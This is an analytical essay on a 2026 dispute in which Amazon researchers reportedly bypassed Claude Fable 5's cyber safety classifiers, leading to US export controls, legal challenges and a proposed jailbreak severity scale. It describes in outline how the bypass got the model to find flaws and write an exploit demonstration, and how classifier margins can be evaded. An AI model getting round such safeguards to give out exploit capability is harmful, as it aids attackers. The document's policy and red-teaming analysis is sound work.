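It is therefore hard to argue that the claim that Mythos Preview was capable was inflated, but fair to say so of any suggestion that only Mythos could find such flaws. The claim that release would be dangerous was a reasonable forecast, but Anthropic did not put the model on general release, so we can't observe what attackers would have done with it. A few months without major attacks would be consistent with the precaution having worked or having been unnecessary.

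By June the debate had shifted to safeguards. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5, which was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5, whose filters detect requests involving cyberattacks and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In its technical report on the two models, Anthropic said these safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break, and the danger of releasing Fable 5 depended on whether it was right.

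## How did a reported jailbreak lead to a national-security order?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. After officials heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US Commerce Department put both models under export controls, which led Anthropic to shut them off for every customer by Friday night. The controls lasted 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes them as the first explicit US government limit on the release of a frontier model.

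Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. A method that fully removed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have given any user roughly the capabilities Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders. Both sides accepted that Amazon researchers had found some way around the safeguards, but they disagreed about how much of the model's restricted capability it unlocked.

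### Friction before the release

The administration and Anthropic were already quarreling over who could use Mythos. Some weeks earlier, according to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad, and the administration had approved it. The company then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut the firm off when the government asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House told reporters that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls during this episode.

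*The Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* treats Amazon's finding as the final prompt for the order. If the *Post* is right, some officials wanted controls before they had Amazon's finding. But its report relies on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo notes that Jeff Bezos, who owns the *Post*, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

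The government apparently did not object to the release itself. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials several times, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic also says that the US government, UK AISI and private groups tried to break the safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

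### From Amazon to the Commerce Department

The Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the reported jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned the problem on a call officials had scheduled about something else, and that they suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) instead cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent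 that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

On Friday morning Bessent met with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and others. The White House had asked the NSA to help review the vulnerabilities. The agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials felt they had "proof" after checking Amazon's findings with the NSA. The NSA had about a day at most for this review, and the public doesn't know what it tested.

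Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than one that removed all the safeguards. Bessent replied that Amodei was making a "bad decision", a senior White House official said. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

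The order's terms left Americans free to use the models but covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models worldwide. Officials had spent the day asking for a withdrawal, but nobody has established whether Lutnick chose the order's terms to bring one about.

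### Two accounts of June 12

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be AI czar, gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes his post. Anthropic had already given its side on Friday night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and people close to the company later added details. The table compares the two accounts.

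| | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos | A narrow bypass that turned up a few simple, already known flaws |
| What evidence there was | Amazon's findings, which the NSA had reviewed | Only "verbal evidence" from the government |
| What warning the company had | Hours of requests to fix or withdraw the model | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
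| How the company responded | Amodei refused to do either | It explained that officials had misunderstood a minor finding |
| Why the order followed | The refusal left officials with no choice | The letter contained no specific explanation |

The accounts conflict less than each side suggests. Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence concerned what the government had supplied, but the company also said on June 12 that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, so it had some basis for its response. Anthropic does not deny that it kept the model on sale. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. An official in a hurry could, in good faith, describe that as a refusal.

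The demand to "fix or withdraw" the model also left Anthropic little choice but to take it down, at least temporarily. Anthropic later closed the bypass by training a new filter, which it announced more than two weeks after the order, and it could hardly have done this in 90 minutes. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". That may be true, but pausing access would have meant withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people (Anthropic's figure) because of a threat that, by the company's account, officials would not describe.

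The timing remains in dispute. An official told Axios that talks with the company lasted for hours early on Friday. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had a call within 75 minutes. Officials also said Amodei had been unavailable because of a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". Most of these details come from anonymous people with a stake in the story, and no call log or transcript is public.

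It is also unclear whether the jailbreak was the main reason for the order. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) quotes a person who said that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a House committee a broader reason, saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

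Officials may have had all of these reasons, but the reasons call for different remedies. A new filter can close a bypass but does nothing about a foreign company that already has access to Mythos. Anthropic could not tell from the letter which concern it had to address.

### The law behind the letter

Export-control law lets the government require a license before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose this requirement by privately notifying a single company in an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public rule or comment period. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under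 the related "deemed export" doctrine, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Anthropic did not publish the letter, and at first lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Bloomberg published it on June 16. In it, Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

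Lutnick used a familiar tool in new ways. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated remote use of a model as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

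The order was also far broader than the provision it relied on, which concerns military intelligence services in listed countries. Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

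The order's legal basis was disputed. Before the text was public, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the text was published, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". It argues that even if users could copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, that would not be a release of the technology, because BIS had previously said that potential access is not a release. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

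Kessler testified that Commerce issued the "is informed" letter without interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments usually examine export license applications, but he said such letters don't require their sign-off. On June 18, four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they understood the law to require for interim controls. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked which technical tests the decision relied on and whether officials had judged other models by the same standard.

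Ten days before the June 12 order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up voluntary cooperation with developers and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. The June 12 order set aside both the administration's own stated policy and BIS's published position on remote access, so it was extraordinary in the sense that it bypassed rules that would otherwise have applied.

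### The security professionals' letter

On Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatures early the following week, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 on June 16. The signatories included security chiefs at Zoom and Sophos and a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA.

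They argued that the bypass only enabled the kind of code review that defenders do every day, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and a Chinese model that anyone can download could do the same. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They wanted future rules to come from a democratic process and rest on scientific evidence, and companies to have time to fix problems before the government acted.

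The letter is good evidence of what many defenders thought of the policy, but weak evidence about the finding, because most of the signatories had not seen Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, founder Katie Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and that her fellow signatories had not. The letter's claim that the capabilities were not unique was also too broad. The evidence on Mythos Preview supports that claim for finding flaws but not for building exploits, where that model had a clear lead. Two security specialists criticized the letter at the time. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its offensive abilities. Zack Korman found the letter's statements contradictory.

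### How serious was the bypass?

Moussouris had read the report because Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She had helped renegotiate an international agreement whose controls on "intrusion software" accidentally covered ordinary defensive work, and she sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Producing the test scripts took several manual steps. She considered the results normal defensive work and thought no one could block such work without making the model worse at repairing software.

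Anthropic's own tests also suggested that Amazon had demonstrated almost no capability beyond that of weaker models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other weaker models found the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

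This doesn't settle what else the bypass could have unlocked. A problem that every model can solve can't show how much more the strongest one could do. An attacker might have used the same technique on difficult code, where Fable 5 could find things that Haiku 4.5 would miss. Officials seem to have reasoned this way, since one told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they didn't reach the level Mythos had set. To test this, evaluators would have to apply the bypass to hard targets and compare Fable 5 with weaker models. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account doesn't describe such a test, and Amazon's report remains private.

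Anthropic uses separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers to monitor requests and answers and block those that look harmful. It deliberately sets them to block many probably harmless requests too, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can therefore get past a classifier and still reach only the probably harmless material in that margin. Anthropic says Amazon's technique was a jailbreak of this kind and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30.

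Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because Kessler referred Congress to CAISI for the assessment of risk. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI formed its view of the original safeguards before or after the order.

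### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend of June 13. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many specialists believe no developer can currently build.

The administration eased the restrictions on June 26, when Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards,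 which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could access the underlying capabilities. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were in place, but Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations while Anthropic negotiated wider access for its partners. Anthropic said its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Its commitments included giving the government earlier access to powerful new models and providing staff to help test them. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

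The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't publish the rate of false alarms before or after the change, so outsiders can't weigh the added false alarms against the benefit. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the change burdens defenders who will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use other models. The fix satisfied the government, but if Anthropic's comparison with those models is right, it took little away from attackers.

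Lutnick kept the power to bring the controls back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the June 30 letter reserves the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no provision for a hearing or appeal. This is at most a partial desecuritization. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

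### Who had to accept the threat claim?

The public heard the government's case only after the order was in force. Lutnick's letter was private, and Sacks made the argument on X the next day, when Fable 5 was already offline. His post was a securitizing move aimed at the public, but the order didn't depend on the public accepting it.

The decisive step took place inside the government. Jassy brought the finding to Bessent, but no report says that Jassy asked for an order, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected one. The NSA's reply gave the claim expert authority. The people whose assent allowed the measure to go ahead were apparently the handful of officials who met and made calls on Friday, above all Lutnick, who signed the letter. Apart from the order itself, the evidence that they were convinced is the anonymous remark about "proof" and Sacks's later account. Congress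 and the other departments that normally review licenses played no formal part.

Calling something a security matter warns others not to interfere, and Anthropic was among those being warned. Officials first asked it to cooperate, and they would not have needed the order if it had agreed. When it didn't, the threat of penalties was enough to make it comply.

The accounts differ on what was under threat. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Herrera and Nolan write that Bessent had taken charge of the response to Mythos largely because cyberattacks might endanger the global financial system. Sacks spoke of a cyberweapon reaching people who shouldn't have it. American national security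 is the referent object that best covers all three, but it is broad enough to cover almost anything. The legal provision also uses the phrase "unacceptable risk" and does not mention survival. That wording alone would suggest cautious risk management, but the measure was among the most drastic the government had ever taken against an AI product.

Anthropic had done much to make the threat credible. In April it had presented Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should have the power to block models if third-party assessments showed they posed unacceptable risks. Sacks used this history against the company. He accused it of lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and then putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

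Anthropic's positions are compatible. It held that the underlying model was dangerous, that the safeguards made Fable 5 acceptable, and that Amazon's technique had not defeated those safeguards in any significant way. It had also asked for a transparent statutory process, and the June letter was not one. But officials who had believed Anthropic's warnings about the model in April now had to trust its judgment that the jailbreak was not dangerous, when it had a product to protect. Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, and the government had allowed the release. Neither side had settled in advance how serious a jailbreak would have to be for the model to be withdrawn.

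## When does a finding justify extraordinary measures?

Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) sets out criteria for judging whether an emergency measure is right, a question securitization theory leaves open. The criteria draw on the just war tradition, centuries of thought about when people may go to war, how they may fight and how they should make peace. An AI evaluation can supply some of the evidence these criteria require. The rest has to come from intelligence reporting, estimates of cost and the conduct of officials.

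### Floyd's criteria

*Symposium introduction*, Floyd's summary for a journal debate about the book, gives five criteria for starting a securitization, three for carrying it out and three for ending it. A government that meets the first five may securitize an issue but has no duty to do so.

Extraordinary measures require an objective existential threat, by which Floyd means a danger with a "sufficiently high probability" of destroying a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people, or of changing their essential character. Because individuals count, an attack that shut down hospitals could qualify even if the state would easily survive it. The threat need not be deliberate. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd cites Covid-19 as proof that governments also securitize threats nobody intended, and an AI system that caused harm by accident would be the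 same kind of threat.

An evaluation supplies only part of the evidence for such a threat. UK AISI's simulations of Mythos Preview showed that a means of attack existed, but not whether anyone wanted to attack a hospital or how well the hospital's defenses would hold. Rataj objects that Floyd's distinction between just and unjust securitization depends on identifying real threats, even though capabilities and intentions are both highly uncertain. Evaluations reduce only the uncertainty about capabilities, so even an alarming finding can't establish by itself that a threat is real.

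Floyd also requires that whatever is under threat be worth defending. A state qualifies if it meets the basic human needs of its people and respects those of outsiders. No test of a model can provide evidence about whether something is worth defending. Hospitals and power grids easily qualify, but a country's lead over its rivals in AI qualifies only if someone can explain whose needs it serves.

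A finding justifies extraordinary measures only if officials sincerely intend to protect what they said was in danger. Evaluators can't measure sincerity, but an observer can check whether officials judged competing models by the same standard and kept to one explanation. The June 2026 order is hard to assess on this point because officials gave several explanations for it.

The expected good of securitizing must outweigh the expected harm, and Floyd counts only protection from the named threat as a good. Officials may not count the leverage they gain over a troublesome company. Evaluators can help estimate the good by measuring marginal capability, because a restriction prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do without the model. They rarely measure the harm of securitizing, part of which falls on defenders who lose a useful tool.

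Securitizing must also have a reasonable chance of success, and a better chance than any less harmful alternative. Comparative tests are most useful for judging this. If evaluators give rival models the same task and several succeed, restricting one model will probably achieve little. If they test a new filter and it works, officials have a less harmful alternative.

Once a securitization is under way, each measure should address only the threat that prompted it, do the least overall harm and respect certain human rights. The securitization must end when the threat does, or immediately if it was unjust from the start. Floyd wants officials to announce the end publicly and take steps to prevent a relapse. Evaluations could be more useful at this stage than they usually are. An emergency order could state in advance which test result would end it, so that nobody has to argue later about whether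 the danger has passed.

Floyd's later work, *When is securitization morally required*, covers cases where a government is not just allowed but obliged to securitize. It adds the condition that securitization be a last resort, so a government that hasn't yet tried the ordinary remedies is at most permitted to securitize.

Criteria this demanding may not suit AI. Floyd designed them for measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved, and she concedes in the book that possibly no real securitization has ever met them. Switching off a chatbot is much less harmful than detention or torture. Paul Roe, one of the critics in the symposium, argues that Floyd defines exceptional measures by their harmful outcomes, whereas the Copenhagen School defined them by a process in which "silence and speed" replace debate. The June order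 was far more exceptional in its process than in its violence. Floyd disputes Roe's distinction but agrees that milder security measures need an ethics of their own, and she holds that greater harm requires a higher threshold of justification. For most AI measures, then, the criteria work better as questions that officials should have to answer than as requirements that every measure must meet.

Ian Loader, a criminologist, raised a practical difficulty in the same symposium. Officials often deny that they are securitizing anything, and securitization happens in moments of "energy, excitement, and anxiety", when few people consult a list of moral principles. This is a good reason to decide beforehand what response each level of danger would call for.

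### Acting before proof

Wæver views securitization negatively and generally prefers to keep issues in ordinary politics. Floyd quotes Wæver's list of securitization's inevitable effects, which includes "the narrowing of choice" and the empowerment of a smaller elite. On this view, a government needs a strong case before it securitizes even a real danger, because every securitization damages democratic politics, including justified ones.

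Advocates of precaution worry more about the danger of waiting. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in the United States in November, points to a series of near misses and argues that the country can't wait to act until Americans are harmed. The limits of evaluations strengthen this argument, because a successful attack might be the only proof that would convince everyone.

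Neither position is enough to decide a case without further facts. Withdrawing a model is dangerous if defenders were using it to repair software before attackers could exploit it, so "better safe than sorry" isn't enough to identify the safe choice. Wæver's list doesn't indicate how large a danger must be to outweigh the drawbacks.

The government can also take precautions without resorting to emergency measures. The November proposal asks for published standards and resident inspectors, which would let the government act before any harm occurred without bypassing any rules. Much of the remaining disagreement is about quantities, and simple arithmetic can show which ones matter most.

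### A numerical example

Suppose that officials are considering a restriction on a model. Let p be the chance of serious harm if they do nothing, L the size of that harm, e the share of it that the restriction would prevent, and C the cost of the restriction. On average the restriction prevents harm worth p × e × L, so it is worth taking if

p × e × L > C

In this invented example, a serious attack would cause a loss (L) of 50 and the restriction has a cost (C) of 1, in the same arbitrary units. If the restriction would prevent 40% of the harm, it would avert a loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20 when an attack is certain, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost once the probability of an attack (p) exceeds 1/20, or 5%. But if rival models offer attackers the same capability, and restricting this one would prevent only 2% of the harm, it would avert a loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1 even if an attack were certain,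 so its expected benefit could never exceed its cost.

| Case | L | e | C | The restriction pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this model has the capability | 50 | 0.4 | 1 | 5% |
| Rival models have it too | 50 | 0.02 | 1 | Never pays |
| Rival models have it, but the harm is ten times larger | 500 | 0.02 | 1 | 10% |
| Only this model has it, but the restriction sets a costly precedent | 50 | 0.4 | 3 | 15% |

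The first two cases differ in the value of e, and evaluators can say much more about e than about p. For the Fable 5 bypass, e was close to zero if the bypass could uncover only flaws that weaker models also found, but it could have been large if the bypass unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 had.

As the third case suggests, a large enough L can justify almost any measure, even when p and e are tiny. Someone can make L that large by claiming that the survival of humanity is at stake. Floyd's demand for a sufficiently high probability prevents this. Even without adopting Floyd's theory, anyone who hears such a claim can at least ask for p and e separately.

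The formula treats p as known, but it never is. Suppose officials think p is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. The average is 8%, so with L at 50 and e at 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.08 × 20 − 1 = 0.6. But if a week of cheap tests would reveal the true value, they could act only if p is 15%. Acting in that case is worth 0.15 × 20 − 1 = 2, and the case has a 50% chance of being true, so the plan is worth 1. Testing first is better unless more than about a quarter of the preventable harm would occur during that week. Uncertainty about p can therefore be a reason to wait, if waiting will reduce it.

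It also matters whether anyone can undo a mistake. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off later, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The case for acting before there is proof is therefore stronger when a model's weights are about to become public. There is still some case for acting early on other models, because nobody can take back an exploit that an attacker has already obtained.

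C should include the effects of setting a precedent, which officials in a hurry are likely to leave out. One emergency order makes the next easier to issue, perhaps on weaker evidence, and foreign customers learn that they can lose access suddenly. If these effects raise C from 1 to 3, the restriction is worthwhile only when p exceeds 15%. A precedent can also have benefits, for example if developers respond by strengthening safeguards before they release a model.

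### Grading jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. In July it published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores.

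| Part of the scale | What assessors ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many attack tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
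| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak exposes a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

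The capability gain from a jailbreak changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero on capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as a precedent. In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Resilient Cyber welcomes the comparison but warns that CVSS worked better as a common language than as a basis for decisions. CVSS scores reflect how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is exposed. Resilient Cyber cites research suggesting that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better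 than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines. Many teams also use a separate system that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber says this system can achieve the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work.

Existing vulnerability scores also transfer poorly to AI. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, and found that scores barely varied across attack types. Three language models helped with the assessments, so some of the similarity may come from the raters. Even so, nearly identical scores don't help decide which jailbreaks matter.

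The jailbreak scale avoids part of the problem by measuring capability gain against existing tools, which makes it a rough guide to e. Discoverability and ease of weaponization bear on p, though neither measures whether anyone wants to attack. But the scale adds these factors, while the formula multiplies them, so a well-known, easy jailbreak that adds little capability can score higher than its expected harm would justify. The scale also doesn't account for where the model is running. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. No level on the scale is tied to any government action.

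Anthropic and its industry partners wrote the draft scale, with some feedback from the government. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the capability gain in Amazon's report was zero, so the finding would have been a CJS-0 while officials were treating it as a national security threat. The scale thus supports Anthropic's position in the dispute. Even if the scale is sound, that is a good reason to have someone else do the scoring, especially for capability gain, which can end the assessment by itself.

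Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with broader membership, such as the security nonprofit OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project. So far the work has stayed within the industry. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks.

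### Who should set the threshold?

Even a perfect scale would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have taken over this decision, which belongs to the public. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. They mainly criticize the military use of AI, and argue that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks has led to safety standards lower than those the United States applies to other critical technology.

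Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr separated the size of a risk, which experts can estimate, from its acceptability, which depends on what people value. One person disabled for a year and 365 people each disabled for a day lose the same number of days, but many people think the first outcome is worse, and no measurement can show whether they are right. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. He held that technologists in a democracy should only quantify the risk, and that letting experts also decide whether to accept it is a mark of an autocratic society.

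The usual reply is that only developers know enough to set sensible thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives some support to both sides. Every member company has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Each company sets the point at which a model needs further tests or stronger safeguards, and judges whether its own models have reached it. The Forum says this can be challenging even for the companies. An official without access to the models and test results would find it harder.

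This reply shows that developers must take part in the measurement, but not that they should decide how much risk the public bears. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes this in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which says that determining acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse". In the formula, experts can estimate e and narrow the range for p, but elected representatives should set the weights that go into L and C.

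Starr's division is less tidy in practice, because evaluators make value judgments whenever they choose which attackers to imitate or how long to keep trying before they report that a model failed. The nuclear precedent is also less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, since the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s. Moving the decision from companies to the government doesn't necessarily give it to the public. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August. However, the threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the developers shouldn't have the last word, and their argument applies just as well to a few officials who decide in private.

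### Could ordinary regulation do the same work?

Regulators of aircraft and medicines can take drastic steps within existing rules. In March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration used powers Congress had already given it to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. US airlines could not fly the aircraft for 20 months. Drug regulators require a manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and they can suspend sales if new dangers appear. These measures can cost a company billions of dollars, but they count as ordinary here because they follow published rules and companies can challenge them.

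The 737 MAX also shows how ordinary regulation can fail. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, and it grounded the plane only after most other countries had. AI regulators would depend on developers' expertise at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or medicines in other ways. People attack a model's safeguards from the day of its release, whereas nobody spends months trying to make an approved drug poisonous. A new drug takes years to test, but a frontier model may be out of date in six months. Aviation investigators publish what they learn so that every airline can fix the fault, but a published jailbreak helps attackers until the developer blocks it. Regulators can't recall a foreign model that people have already downloaded.

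None of this rules out regulation in advance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that federal agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months, modeled on the categories used for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. Each level would require particular safeguards, and federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, much as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The proposal uses national-security language throughout, but most of its measures are ordinary regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue for bringing AI into conventional policymaking instead of routinely securitizing it.

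A regulator with such powers could have handled a report like Amazon's routinely. Its examiners would have tested the bypass against a published scale, and the company would have known which result would force it to withdraw the model. A statute would still need an emergency power so that the government could act quickly on sudden discoveries. Congress could make emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless an independent test confirmed the danger, and could let companies appeal them.

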